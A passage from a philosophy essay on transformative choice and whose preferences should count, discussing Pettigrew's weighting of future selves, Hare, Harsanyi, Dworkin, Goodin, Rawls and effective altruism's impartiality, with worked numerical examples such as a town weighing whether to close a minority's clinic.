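Nine months of data on 39 recruits can't show whether the woman would be safe over a whole career in finance, even if she kept her flat and her old friends. The recruits also had suitable values when they joined, so they had little need to adapt, whereas she would start without a banker's values. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, which uses two German surveys covering more than 25 years, reports that values keep developing throughout life, though more slowly than in youth, and that concern for others becomes more important with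 age. That is mildly reassuring for someone who fears becoming selfish, but the surveys weren't about bankers.

The Stoic objection applies even if such changes are rare. Whenever you can predict that you would adapt, you need to know how much weight to give your adapted self.

### Giving more weight to similar selves

Pettigrew's remedy is to give a self more weight the closer its values are to your present ones. In the oppressive society, you might give your past self a weight of 0.4, your present self 0.5 and your future self 0.1. Then:

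- adapting scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 12 = 4.8;
- reform scores 0.4 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.

The verdict is now in favour of reform. More generally, if the future self has a weight of w, adapting wins only when:

w > (n − m) / (k − m)

With these utilities, the right-hand side is a quarter. Equal weights gave the future self a third, which was enough for adapting to win, but a tenth isn't.

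Pettigrew thinks the weights may depend on more than closeness of values. You can give more weight to selves who share more of your memories and beliefs, and to past selves whose sacrifices have benefited you. When he compares values, he counts only those that are relevant to the decision. His example of an irrelevant value is how you would feel about George Eliot, who died in 1880, being prime minister from 2020 to 2024. A future self who agreed with the woman about Eliot but disagreed with her about charity wouldn't count as close to her.

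Pettigrew also thinks this method deals better with greedy future selves. In his example, Fernando must decide whether to commit part of his pension to charity, but his future self will want to keep the money. If the weights depended only on how far away retirement was, the future self could outvote the present one just by wanting the money badly enough. If they depend on closeness, the future self gets less weight the greedier he is. Pettigrew says this loss of weight offsets the stronger desire, so Fernando still gives the money away.

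This follows only if the weight falls fast enough. Suppose the self who adapts to oppression would value adapting at 104 instead of 12. Even if you halved that self's weight to 0.05, adapting would score 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 104 = 9 and beat reform. For reform to win, the weight would have to fall below 0.02. Pettigrew suggests ways to measure the distance between two sets of values but doesn't settle how quickly the weight should fall as the distance grows.

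The result also depends on how many selves you count. Suppose each year of your life counts as one self, you ignore the past, and you would spend forty years as someone who approved of the oppression. Reform then wins only if those forty selves have less than a quarter of the total weight, which means each must count for less than 1/120 as much as your present self. It is hard to call that giving your own values "a bit more weight". You could instead treat the forty years as a single self because your values wouldn't change during them. But then someone who changed her mind every year would have forty selves, and her future would get more influence just because her values were less stable.

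### Anna's promise

Pettigrew supports his remedy with Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist and his wife, whom Pettigrew calls Pyotr and Anna. Pyotr signs away his future estates and makes Anna promise never to let him take them back. He later loses his ideals, as he feared he would, and asks her to cancel the document. Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. This is puzzling because you can usually release someone from a promise they made to you.

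Parfit's explanation is that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, not the man to whom Anna made the promise. He therefore cannot release her from it, just as Pettigrew could not release his father from a promise to Pettigrew's mother. Parfit thinks such cases depend on how strongly the two selves are connected. The older Pyotr presumably remembers being young, so Pettigrew concludes that the connection must depend partly on shared values and not on memory alone.

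Suppose Pyotr changes in the opposite direction. As a young man he is a callous landowner who fears he may become softer, so he makes Anna promise never to let him give his land to the peasants. Twenty years later he has become a socialist, and he begs her to let him. His two selves differ exactly as much as in Parfit's version, so Anna should be just as firmly bound by her promise. Many people will think she should let him give the land away. If so, they probably sided with the young man in the original story at least partly because they thought his values were better.

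The same difficulty arises for Fernanda in Susanne Burri's reversed version of Fernando's case. Giving more weight to her closer selves would commit her pension money to portraits instead of charity.

Pettigrew also considers judging values directly, by giving no weight at all to a self whose values are impermissible, such as one who has come to approve of oppression. Zero differs from a very small weight because no strength of feeling can overcome it. In the example of the oppressive society, your past and present selves would share all the weight, and reform would win by 6 to 4 however satisfied the future self would be. Pettigrew says we might well want such a rule, but it wouldn't help with people who merely sell out, since their new values are permissible. The rule also requires a way to tell which values are impermissible.

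### Is this the narrow approach by degrees?

The strictest version of the narrow approach counts only people who share your values. Weighting selves by closeness replaces that cut-off with a gradual decline, but it still rewards agreement with your present values, so the charge of bias seems to apply here too. Suppose the woman is badly wrong about what matters. A later self would get nearly full weight after correcting a small part of her mistake, but less after correcting all of it, because that self would be further from who she is now. The more mistaken she is now, the less weight she gives to a fully corrected self.

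You might defend the method by saying that the weights don't depend on who is right. People often care more about a friend's wishes than a stranger's without thinking that the friend has better judgement. If the woman gives the banker less weight because she is less closely connected to the banker, she isn't calling the banker unreliable, so she isn't dismissing disagreement in the way Independence forbids.

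This is a good reply, but it supports only part of Pettigrew's proposal. The banker will remember the woman's childhood, love her parents and live with the results of her choices. Those connections are reasons to give the banker's values weight whether or not the two agree. It is less clear why agreement should strengthen a connection so much. Many people would think worse of you, for example, if you cared less about your brother's wishes as his politics moved away from yours.

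Authenticity may be a better justification. Someone who learns to approve of oppression because it makes life easier has sold out, and it seems right that she shouldn't plan her life around the satisfaction that selling out would bring. But her reason for changing is the problem. Suppose the banker stopped giving because she discovered that the charities she supported were doing harm. She hasn't sold out, yet her preferences may be just as far from the woman's as those of a banker who got used to luxury. The woman would give both bankers the same low weight, because she would consider how far their preferences had moved but not why.

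Pettigrew also shares Sebo and Paul's worry that equal weights would alienate people from their own decisions. Peter Railton discussed a similar complaint against utilitarianism, which requires you to count everyone's interests equally. Utilitarians can answer that it is self-indulgent to put your own projects first. For example, Bernard Williams described a partly fictional Gauguin who leaves his family in France to paint in Tahiti, and many readers think he should have stayed. Pettigrew believes this answer doesn't work when you are only choosing between your own selves, because it isn't immoral to favour your present self over a later one.

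That may be true of someone deciding whether to take up sailing, but the woman's career will also affect strangers who might die without her donations. If she favours her present values because it feels more comfortable, those strangers have grounds to complain.

Connection and authenticity are even less help with other people's values. The woman shares no memories with a farmer in another country, and she can't betray her own values by becoming him. If she gave strangers more weight the closer their values were to hers, she would just be favouring people who agreed with her.

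So Pettigrew's method seems to be a milder, graded form of the narrow approach. A self who disagrees with the woman can still change the decision if that self has some weight and feels strongly enough, as long as weight doesn't fall too fast as disagreement grows. That may be all the openness the woman needs if she is choosing between two ways of life that affect hardly anyone else. But if she wants to find out whether she is wrong about what matters, she should be wary of a rule that gives less weight to the selves who disagree with her most.

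### Paying to change your mind

If she always gives her present self the most weight, her weights will change as time passes, and her preferences probably will too. Someone could then exploit those changes to take her money. Pettigrew imagines a friend who has spare tickets for two musicals, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton*, so you pay a little for that ticket instead of taking the other for free. In the afternoon you prefer *In the Heights*, so you pay a little more to switch to the ticket you could have had for nothing.

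The woman might do this with her ideals. Suppose she spends £500 on a legal agreement to give away a tenth of her future income, and ten years later the banker spends £500 to get out of it. She would have been £1,000 better off if she had never signed.

Arif Ahmed uses this kind of argument against Parfit's suggestion that you may care less about future selves who are less connected to you. Ahmed holds that people who can be exploited in this way are irrational. You could avoid the problem by never changing how much weight you give each self. But Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to do this is to give them all equal weight, which would bring back alienation and the Stoic objection.

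He prefers to deny that being exploitable makes you irrational. You have no particular reason to expect that anyone will offer you this pair of trades. If somebody does, you will choose badly, but no other preferences would serve you better in every situation. If you had preferred *In the Heights* all day, you would have saved money in the example. But if your friend had let you choose only in the morning, you would have picked *In the Heights*, which would have been the worse choice by the preferences you actually had that morning.

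He contrasts this with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40 percent sure that Andi is under six feet. You would pay £9 for a bet that wins £10 if Andi is under five feet, and accept £4 for a bet on which you must pay out £10 if Andi is under six feet. You would lose at least £5 whatever Andi's height. Here too, you might never meet anyone who offers you both bets. But a mathematical result shows that some consistent set of beliefs would do better than yours, however tall Andi is, when you average over all the bets you might face. So you have a good reason to change your beliefs. There is no similar result for changing preferences, because you need a fixed set of utilities to judge which preferences do better, and the morning self and the afternoon self have different utilities.

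Pettigrew is right that this doesn't show that changing your mind is irrational, but his comparison with an institution makes the waste harder to excuse. If each new head of a university paid to undo what the last one had done, the university would lose money that all of them could have used. The woman's selves disagree about the pledge, but they would all rather keep the £1,000. If she can foresee that the banker will buy her way out, she shouldn't pay for the pledge. She could also do what Pyotr did and make the pledge harder to escape, but she would then be using her temporary power to overrule a later self she is supposed to owe something to.

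### How much does this help her decide?

Weighting by closeness can also give odd results for people who are dissatisfied with their own values. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. He knows that he gradually would if he spent time with his friend Gail. If Giang weights his selves by closeness, he must give less weight to the self who has changed, although that is who he wants to be.

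Giang could instead weight each future self by how much he would like to have its values. Pettigrew rejects this use of preferences about preferences in a chapter of only three pages. In a 2021 review of Pettigrew's book, David Strohmaier suggests that readers may think the idea deserves more space, especially as it returns later. Weighting selves this way would work well for Giang, but it would also let a complacent person who didn't want to change ignore every future self who had changed, so it is no less narrow than weighting by closeness.

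Burri admires the book but doubts that it can tell people what to do. Her *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* points out that, in his theory, rationality's only constraint on the weights is that they add up to one. Fernando can therefore justify either choice by picking suitable weights. Burri thinks the theory is more useful for checking a decision you have already reached. If no weights would support it, you should find out why. For instance, suppose the woman's past, present and future selves would all rate her life above 50 if she chose law and below 50 if she chose finance. No weights could then justify choosing finance, and she should ask what made it look attractive.

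Pettigrew doesn't claim his list of considerations is complete, so Burri notes that people can add others. For example, she suggests giving more weight to morally better preferences. Anna could then keep her promise to the young socialist but break the one to the young landowner, though she would first have to judge which of her husband's values were better.

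## May some preferences be left out, and by what standard?

The woman choosing a career has much in common with the banker she might become, including her childhood and her parents. But most of the people her choice affects are strangers, and some of them want things she finds abhorrent. If she decides whose preferences count without considering who shares her commitments, it isn't obvious how she can exclude anyone, even people who want their neighbours to suffer.

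### Hare's fanatic

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought she shouldn't leave them out. He argued for this in an essay of 1976, which Sen and Williams (1982) included in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. In Hare's view, when you say that someone ought to do something, you commit yourself to the same judgement about every situation exactly like this one, including those in which you are the person who suffers for it. So you should imagine being each of the people affected, with that person's desires in place of your own, and do what you would want overall if you had to occupy all their positions in turn. Since you might be any of them, you give equally strong desires equal weight. (Hare counts only what people would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly.)

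He treats an ideal as one more desire, and says that in a moral decision "it makes no difference who has the ideal". You are usually both the judge and one of the people affected, so you set your ideals aside when judging, except to count them along with everyone else's, in proportion to their strength. You don't have to give them up, and you can pursue them freely where that doesn't interfere with anyone else.

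This is an early form of the wide approach, four decades before Sebo and Paul, and Hare is describing what they call bracketing. He also has an answer to the evaluation problem: if you strip yourself of all your desires before you judge, the desires of the people you are imagining determine your decision. The woman would borrow her standards from everybody else, but she would still need a rule for combining them. Hare thinks the rule follows from the logic of words like "ought", so she needn't value anything in particular to accept it. This is hard to believe, because someone can use the word "ought" correctly and still think that a cruel desire deserves less weight than a kind one of the same strength.

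Hare calls a person who refuses to treat ideals in this way a fanatic. His main example in *Toleration and Fanaticism* (1963) is a fascist who tramples on other people's interests for the sake of an ideal. Demanding consistency won't stop him, since a Nazi could sincerely agree that he ought to be killed if he turned out to be Jewish. In the later essay, Hare responds by counting the Nazi's ideal as a desire and weighing it against the desires of all the people the Nazi wants to be rid of, which will nearly always outweigh it.

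The Nazi's ideal is outweighed, but Hare has to treat everyone else's convictions the same way. Suppose the woman believes that torturing prisoners is wrong, and that it would be just as wrong if she didn't mind it. Hare counts this belief as a desire for a world without torture, with the same weight as somebody's equally strong desire for a new car. The prisoners' own desires will probably still decide the matter. But she thought she had a reason to stop the torture, and Hare's sum includes only her desire that it stop, added to theirs. The weight of that desire depends on how strongly she feels, although, as John Rawls remarks in the same collection, the strength of a conviction is no argument for its truth.

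Bernard Williams thought it absurd to ask people to set aside their deepest projects whenever a utilitarian calculation goes against them. Hare replies that Christian humility asks for exactly that, and that what Williams calls "integrity" is self-centredness. That may be a fair answer to Williams's example of Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint. But it is a poor answer to someone who won't set aside her opposition to torture, because she isn't putting herself first.

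### A town and its clinic

It helps to have an example with numbers. Suppose a town has 100 people, 90 in the majority and 10 in a minority. The council is deciding whether to close the clinic that serves the minority and spend the savings on a tax cut for the majority. The majority includes 40 people who hate the minority and would enjoy its loss. Another 40 bear it no ill will, but their religion teaches that its members should have a humble place in life. The last 10 have friends in the minority. Everyone's preferences are well informed, and the invented figures below all use the same scale:

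| Who | Why they care | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in the minority | They lose their clinic | −20 | −200 |
| 90 in the majority | They pay less tax | +1 | +90 |
| 40 haters | They enjoy the minority's loss | +3 | +120 |
| 40 believers | They think the minority should have less | +4 | +160 |
| 10 friends | They want the minority to do well | −3 | −30 |

If the council counts everything, as Hare recommends, the total for closing the clinic is +140, so it should close.

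Hare concedes that if the Nazis' desire to be rid of the Jews were intense enough to outweigh the suffering it caused, it ought to be satisfied. But he thinks it obvious that no real Nazi had such an intense desire. He also warns against testing a theory on fantastic cases. He argues that people need simple moral principles, such as a rule against persecuting minorities, that they can teach their children and follow under stress. These principles suit the situations people actually meet, so if an intuition based on them conflicts with the sum of preferences in a bizarre case, Hare thinks the intuition may well be wrong.

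The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, points out that nobody in such a case needs to feel anything very intensely. There only need to be enough people. In the town, a hater gains 3 and a patient loses 20, but the desires of 67 haters would be enough to outweigh the losses of 10 patients. In general, if each member of the minority loses L and each hater gains G, the haters outweigh the minority whenever:

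number of haters / number in the minority > L / G

For the same reason, discounting hateful preferences wouldn't help much. If the council gave them a tenth of their normal weight, it would take 667 haters instead of 67 to produce the same result. Only a weight of zero removes the problem, which is also why Pettigrew considered zero for future selves with impermissible values.

Chang adds that the difficult cases needn't be far-fetched. A government's decision on an immigration rule or a housing policy might be so close that some citizens' dislike of a race could tip it. Someone can think this over at leisure, with all the facts, and still conclude that the dislike shouldn't count. Hare hasn't shown that such a person is mistaken. Giving equal weight to equal interests might require considering what people's desires are about as well as how strong they are.

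### Leaving out malice

The economist John Harsanyi, also a utilitarian, agrees with Hare that only well-informed and carefully reasoned preferences should count. In his contribution to Sen and Williams's collection, he also excludes antisocial preferences, listing sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that we ought to help other people out of goodwill towards them, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of him has "no claim for a hearing".

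If the council leaves out the haters' 120, the total falls from +140 to +20, so the clinic still closes. The believers aren't spiteful. They might be sorry that the minority has to have less, and hope its members will be content. Harsanyi could reply that real goodwill would have made them doubt their religion, but then he would be excluding their preferences because of a mistaken doctrine rather than malice. He admits he has no general theory of which interests are legitimate. Chang reports that by 1988 Harsanyi had decided to exclude a much larger class of preferences, which would have included the believers'.

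Like the test against cruelty, Harsanyi's filter can be used only under partial bracketing, because it relies on goodwill, which is a value. Harsanyi acknowledges that nobody can prove by reason alone that people must care about humanity, and he says his arguments are for those who already do. Nearly everyone the woman knows shares her goodwill, so it may not feel to her like a personal commitment, but the haters would say that she is judging them by it.

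### Leaving out other people's business

Ronald Dworkin instead draws the line between personal preferences, which concern what you will have or enjoy yourself, and external preferences, which concern what other people should have. He used the distinction in a 1976 essay for The New York Review of Books to explain what was wrong with racial segregation at the University of Texas law school, even though most Texans after the war probably favoured it. A white applicant might favour segregation because it improves his own chances of a place, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one.

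Dworkin argues that utilitarianism attracts people because it seems to treat them as equals, and that it stops doing so when it counts external preferences. Suppose a town is short of medicine, and many healthy citizens want a white patient to get it instead of a black patient who needs it more. If officials count these preferences, the black patient may go without because other people think less of him.

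Dworkin excludes kind external preferences too. Suppose some people who never swim want a new pool because they admire athletes. If the council counts their wish, each swimmer benefits from an admirer's preference as well as his own, which Dworkin calls double counting. Similarly, if friends' sympathy counted, a popular patient could get the last dose ahead of a lonely one who was sicker.

In the town, the council would therefore ignore the haters, the believers and the friends. That leaves 90 for the tax cut against 200 for the clinic, a total of −110, so the clinic stays open.

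Michael Winger, a lawyer, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that arguments for welfare programmes and charity also have to depend on external preferences. Dworkin has a good answer, which is that the poor have personal preferences for food and shelter, and those count in full whether or not anyone sympathises. He also accepts arguments that don't rely on preferences, such as that a more equal society is more just even if its citizens prefer inequality. The woman's concern for distant strangers is an external preference, so it wouldn't count under this filter, but the strangers' own wish not to get malaria already would.

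H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law, thought Dworkin had the counting backwards. He suggested that ignoring what someone wants for other people undercounts that person. In the town, each believer cares four times as much about his religious ideal as about his tax bill, but only his preference about the tax bill counts. This method counts nearly all the preferences of a person who cares mostly about himself, but hardly any of the preferences of a person who has given his life to a cause. Dworkin later explained that he meant the phrase "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

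Dworkin also argued that utilitarians can't consistently remain neutral about a political preference that amounts to denying their own theory. They hold that everyone's preferences should count equally, whereas a Nazi wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied than Jews because of who they are. Chang finds this argument too strong. A utilitarian can think the Nazi's theory false, try to talk him out of it, and still believe that his preferences count for as long as he has them. The argument would also exclude far too much, because anyone who follows a rival theory of justice is denying utilitarianism, including people who are at least as committed to equality as utilitarians are.

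Chang keeps a narrower version of the filter. Dworkin would exclude even a wish about your own life if it depended on a moral view, for example a wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that the government would then have a reason to stop environmentalists from recycling, since their satisfaction in it wouldn't count as a benefit. He would count moral preferences about how to live your own life, such as the woman's wish to live simply, and leave out those about how others should live, such as her wish that bankers should live simply.

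Chang bases this on equal concern and respect for everyone. That is attractive, but Hart also appealed to equal concern and reached the opposite conclusion. To choose between them, the woman has to decide whether respecting the believers means giving weight to their religion or only to their lives. She can't settle that by arithmetic, and the believers would probably say their religion matters more.

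### Laundering preferences

In *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010; first published in 1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin hopes to exclude perverse preferences for reasons found in people's own preferences, without appealing to anybody else's values. He first asks why a council shouldn't simply give the minority a legal right to its clinic. That would save the clinic, but Goodin thinks the council would already have disrespected the minority by counting other people's wish to humiliate them. He would rather leave that wish out of the sum from the start.

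He has five grounds for doing so:

- People's choices can misrepresent what they want, as when they act on false information.
- People might agree to ignore one another's meddlesome preferences, each on condition that the others do the same.
- Someone may have a preference that he wishes he didn't have.
- A person's deeper preferences may imply that he should want something he denies wanting.
- The purpose of adding up preferences may itself rule some of them out.

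Suppose 25 of the 40 haters are ashamed of their hatred and wish they could get rid of it. On the third ground, the council can ignore their 75 points out of respect for what they themselves want. The total falls from +140 to +65, and the clinic still closes. The other 15 haters and the believers have no such regrets.

An agreement to ignore all meddlesome preferences would bring the total down to −110, as Dworkin's filter does. But the 90 people in the majority have little reason to agree, since they lose nothing important if the other 10 go on disapproving of them. They might accept the agreement if they expected to be a minority one day, or if they thought it was fair. In the second case, the council would be relying on their sense of fairness rather than their preferences about the clinic.

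Goodin adapts an ingenious argument about implied preferences from Hegel. A sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog because the man has a dignity that the dog lacks. If the law treated the man as a beast, humiliating him would please the sadist no more than kicking the dog. The sadist's pleasure therefore requires public policy to respect his victim's dignity, and the council serves his deeper preference by refusing what he asks for. But plenty of people have enjoyed humiliating others with the law's full support. A sadist needs his victim to feel degraded, and a person can feel that whatever the law says.

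For his last ground, Goodin quotes Harsanyi's argument that we add up preferences because we sympathise with people, and sympathy can't oblige us to help sadists. This ground would exclude the remaining haters' preferences, but it relies on the same value as Harsanyi's own filter and has the same trouble with the believers. Goodin concedes that we may want to launder preferences more thoroughly than people's own preferences can justify, and that we would then have to fall back on ideals.

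People also launder some of their own preferences. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often voted differently on public works than they had said they would, because they gave more weight to the community's interests as the meeting went on. Many people are also embarrassed to argue in public for what they want in private. The haters might not say at a town hall meeting that they would enjoy watching the minority go without a doctor. But if everyone in the town shared their hatred, they could say it and others would approve.

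Goodin's filter comes closest to working without outside values, but it's the least reliable of the three when someone's hatred is wholehearted. Most of the filter would leave the coherent Caligula's preferences in place, because he has examined his cruelty and is glad of it.

### Rawls and the common ranking of lives

Harsanyi, Dworkin and Goodin disagree about which preferences should go into the sum, while Rawls objects to the sum itself. To add up or even compare how well off people are, you need a ranking that covers people with very different aims. In his paper for Sen and Williams, Rawls examines a way to get such a ranking, taken from the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Kenneth Arrow.

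Suppose a climber wants to live in the mountains and a sailor wants to live by the sea. They seem to have different preferences. But you can include a person's tastes in the description of the life, and ask both of them to rank "being a climber in the mountains", "being a sailor in the mountains" and so on. If everything that makes people differ goes into the description, nothing remains to make their rankings differ, and everyone should agree. In symbols:

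w = u(x, y)

Here w is how well off someone is, x is their circumstances (such as income and rights), and y is everything about them that affects their satisfaction, including their abilities, aims and attachments. The function u is the same for everyone.

Rawls points out that this ranking could be people's own only if each of them preferred whichever life stood higher, including its aims. They would then be ready to drop their convictions and loyalties whenever a different set promised more satisfaction overall. Rawls calls them "bare persons" because they have no aims they are committed to keeping. He thinks the idea makes sense only if the good is some agreeable feeling that every life contains in varying amounts. Arrow was uneasy about it too, and wrote that reducing a person to a list of qualities seemed to deny his individuality.

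*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a post on an online forum, makes the same point with an imaginary pill. A happy person who took it would abandon her career, her goals and the people she loves, but her wellbeing would go up. If only wellbeing mattered to how her life went, taking the pill would be better for her. But she might refuse out of loyalty to what she loves now, and according to the post, taking it could then be worse for her.

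A utilitarian could answer that nobody has to live by the ranking. The council could use it only to find out who most needs a clinic, and leave people to choose their own aims. This answers the worry about bare persons, but not another of Rawls's points. He imagines a society in which half the people live gently and contemplate nature, and the other half love risk and competition. Each half finds the other's way of life distasteful. They won't agree on a ranking of whole lives, so whoever draws one up must favour one side's view of what makes a life go well.

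Rawls would therefore compare people only by their share of what he calls primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which people need whatever their aims are. He doesn't weigh the strength of their desires. He also gives no weight to aims that people could pursue only by violating justice. If the minority was already the poorest group, he presumably wouldn't let the majority cut its own taxes at the expense of the clinic, however many believers there were.

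Rawls openly relies on values here, starting from the idea that citizens are free and equal, which the believers deny. But he asks people to agree on much less than a ranking of whole lives. The gentle half and the competitive half could both accept his principles and still disapprove of each other.

### Welfare and outlook

The council can ignore what the haters want for the minority and still count the haters' own welfare. They get ill and pay taxes like anyone else, and in all the sums above, their tax cut counted for as much as their neighbours' did. Similarly, a hospital can set a racist's broken leg without asking him which other patients it should admit. Counting a person's welfare is different from counting that person's view of what matters, so someone who finds the view abhorrent can still give the welfare its full weight.

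The distinction is not tidy, because the haters would enjoy the minority's loss, and enjoyment is usually part of welfare. In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng separates two kinds of altruism. He counts the happiness you feel because your friend is happy, but leaves out a wish for your friend's happiness that makes no difference to how you feel, since your friend's happiness is already in the sum. By the same reasoning, the council would leave out a believer's calm disapproval of the clinic but would have to count a hater's glee. Williams suggested that utilitarians could refuse to count distress that people feel only because of views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. They could presumably refuse to count glee on the same ground, but they would again be judging the haters' views.

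Philosophers also disagree about what welfare includes. Some think your life goes better whenever you get what you want, so a devout man is worse off if his religion fails, even if he never finds out. Others count only his experiences, or his health and friendships. The woman would have to take a position on this before she could separate anyone's welfare from their outlook.

Even a rough separation would help the woman compare her rating with the banker's. In the invented numbers, she rates the life of a banker who has lost her commitment at 10, and the banker rates it at 80. Part of the 80 presumably reflects comfort, interesting work and good company. The rest may reflect the banker's belief that she owes strangers nothing and is right to spend the money on herself. The woman can count the comfort, work and company without counting the belief. But then she also has to leave her own belief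 about strangers out of her 10, which is so low mainly because strangers won't get the money. The two may then roughly agree about how pleasant the life would be. They would still disagree about how much the strangers matter, and neither can settle that by reporting how strongly she feels.

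## Does the impartiality of effective altruism require the wide approach?

The woman choosing a career might agree with her future banker self about how pleasant a banker's life would be, and still disagree with her about how much strangers matter. Sebo and Paul suspect that effective altruists will tend to give weight to both opinions, because they value impartiality. Their argument takes up only a few sentences:

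1. Narrow and wide answers to their three questions (about possible selves, other people and bracketing) have similar advantages and disadvantages.
2. So an effective altruist should probably answer all three narrowly or all three widely.
3. Effective altruists tend to favour impartiality over partiality.
4. So they will tend to favour the wide answer to all three.

They claim only that there is "at least some reason" to expect such a preference. If they are right, the banker is not a special case. The woman has to decide whether to give weight only to her own current preferences or to a great many others as well, including those of her enemies.

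### Must the three answers match?

Two choices can have the same kinds of advantages and disadvantages in very different amounts. Buying cheap socks and buying a cheap parachute both save money at some risk to quality, but you can reasonably do one without the other.

If the woman gives wide answers about possible selves and other people, she has more preferences to consider. This takes more work, but she can still use her values to sort them. If she also gives a wide answer about bracketing, she puts some or all of those values aside and may be unable to sort the preferences. Wide answers to the first two questions even give her a reason to answer the third narrowly, because they let in more preferences that she finds repugnant.

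The advantages differ too. Sebo and Paul say the wide answers about possible selves and other people have the advantage of avoiding paradoxes, such as the circle among her three possible careers. They mention bias in the narrow answer about bracketing, but no paradox.

The argument also shifts from what effective altruists *should* do to what they *will tend* to prefer. Vegetarians may tend to like yoga, but vegetarianism doesn't require it. To show that effective altruists ought to take the wide approach, Sebo and Paul would have to derive it from the kind of impartiality effective altruists are committed to.

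### Two kinds of impartiality

MacAskill's definition of effective altruism includes equal concern for everyone's wellbeing, which is impartiality between beneficiaries. The wide approach needs impartiality between values, which means giving weight to value systems without favouring your own. A doctor can treat patients strictly according to need without giving equal weight to the patients' theories of medicine. Similarly, the woman can count everyone's wellbeing equally without giving any weight to the opinion that some people's wellbeing doesn't matter.

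The two kinds of impartiality can also conflict. Suppose she is helping to set a hospital's budget. She values men's and women's health equally, but a colleague gives women's health no value at all. If she gives his view a weight of w and her own the rest, then for every 1 that a man's health counts, a woman's counts:

(1 − w) × 1 + w × 0 = 1 − w

Suppose an effective altruist believes that all patients matter equally, and her colleague believes that women's health doesn't matter. If she gives both views equal weight, women's health will count half as much as men's. Giving his view any weight makes her less impartial between patients. She could refuse to treat views like his impartially, but her reason would be her own belief that patients matter equally.

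The two kinds of impartiality differ less if wellbeing consists in getting what you want, and what you want includes your moral ideals. Counting everyone's wellbeing equally would then mean counting their ideals too, as Hare thought. But MacAskill's definition doesn't specify what wellbeing is, and an effective altruist who thinks it consists in health or happiness doesn't have this reason to count anyone's ideals.

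Sebo and Paul may instead have meant that effective altruists take disagreement seriously when the other side seems equally informed and rational. Such modesty about your own judgement is a good reason to listen to the banker, but it has no special connection with effective altruism. A mother who cares only about her own children has just as much reason to listen to well-informed people who disagree with her about how to raise them. This modesty also requires only that you treat other people's values as evidence that yours may be wrong, not that you give those values a share in the decision.

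### Can impartiality justify setting itself aside?

Impartiality is itself one of the woman's values, and many people reject it. If she takes the wide approach because she is impartial, she must then set her impartiality aside and decide whose preferences count without considering who shares it, even though it was her reason for taking the approach. If a man who believes in looking after his own family first asked why she was consulting him at all, she couldn't answer without appealing to the value she had set aside.

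Sebo and Paul's comparison of effective altruists with indirect utilitarians suggests a reply. Indirect utilitarians think people will produce more happiness if they don't calculate the consequences of everything they do. An indirect utilitarian might keep her promises out of habit and defend the habit on utilitarian grounds. Similarly, the woman's commitment to doing good could support a policy of ignoring that commitment when she decides who counts, so she wouldn't be contradicting herself. A judge who withdraws from his brother's trial does so because he cares about justice, and he still cares about it after he withdraws.

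But a policy she adopts for this reason can be only as wide as the reason allows. Suppose she finds that giving weight to the family man's values means she saves a tenth fewer lives. Her commitment to doing good then gives her a reason to stop. The family man might think the policy had worked very well, because she had started visiting her parents. Whether the policy "does more good" depends on the standard used to judge it, and she still uses her own standard to decide whose values count.

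Even by that standard, the policy would be hard to test. Sebo and Paul point out that when an experience may transform you, you lack evidence about both which option to choose and which decision procedure to use.

### Acting on values you only half believe

The woman can give other values weight without setting aside her own by assigning each moral view a probability and weighing its recommendations accordingly. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defended a version of this approach in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*.

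Suppose she is 70 percent confident in effective altruism and 30 percent confident that duties to family come first. On the first view, finance is worth 100 and law 50. On the second, finance is worth −100, because she would never be at home, and law is worth 20. Then:

- finance scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−100) = 40;
- law scores 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41.

Law wins narrowly, although she thinks the view that favours it is probably false.

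This largely avoids the self-application problem, because impartiality is one of the views she is unsure about, and she doesn't have to set it aside for impartial reasons. But the probabilities are her own, so she will give almost no weight to a view that strikes her as absurd. Independence limits this a little, because under it she can't set the probabilities by assuming that she is right. She also needs a common scale for the two views, and a view with extreme claims can dominate the calculation. If the family view rated finance at −1,000, she should choose law even if she gave that view only a 5 percent chance of being true.

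### Sharing with people who disagree

She could also give weight to other people's values as a form of cooperation, without thinking that those values might be correct. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up with far more than the rest will spend some of their money on each person's favourite cause.

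Karnofsky guesses that in some causes, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten people, each cares about a different cause, and one of them will get all the money. If that person spends everything on one cause, it gains 2 units and the other nine gain nothing. If the money is split equally, every cause gains 1. Before they know who will be rich, each person should therefore expect:

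- without the agreement, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units for their cause;
- with the agreement, 1 unit for certain.

Each can accept the agreement for the sake of their own values, so they don't need a neutral standard for judging one another's. This is an advantage over the other arguments for the wide approach. But the person who has the money never made the agreement, and keeping to it would halve what she could do for her cause. Karnofsky thinks she should keep to it anyway because she would have agreed to it, but this appeals to fairness, which is another value that somebody might reject.

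The agreement also includes a wide range of values. If one of the ten is a sadist, his cause gets a tenth of the money. A real bargain might exclude him, but it would also exclude chickens and people who haven't been born, because they have nothing to offer in return.

### George and the weapons laboratory

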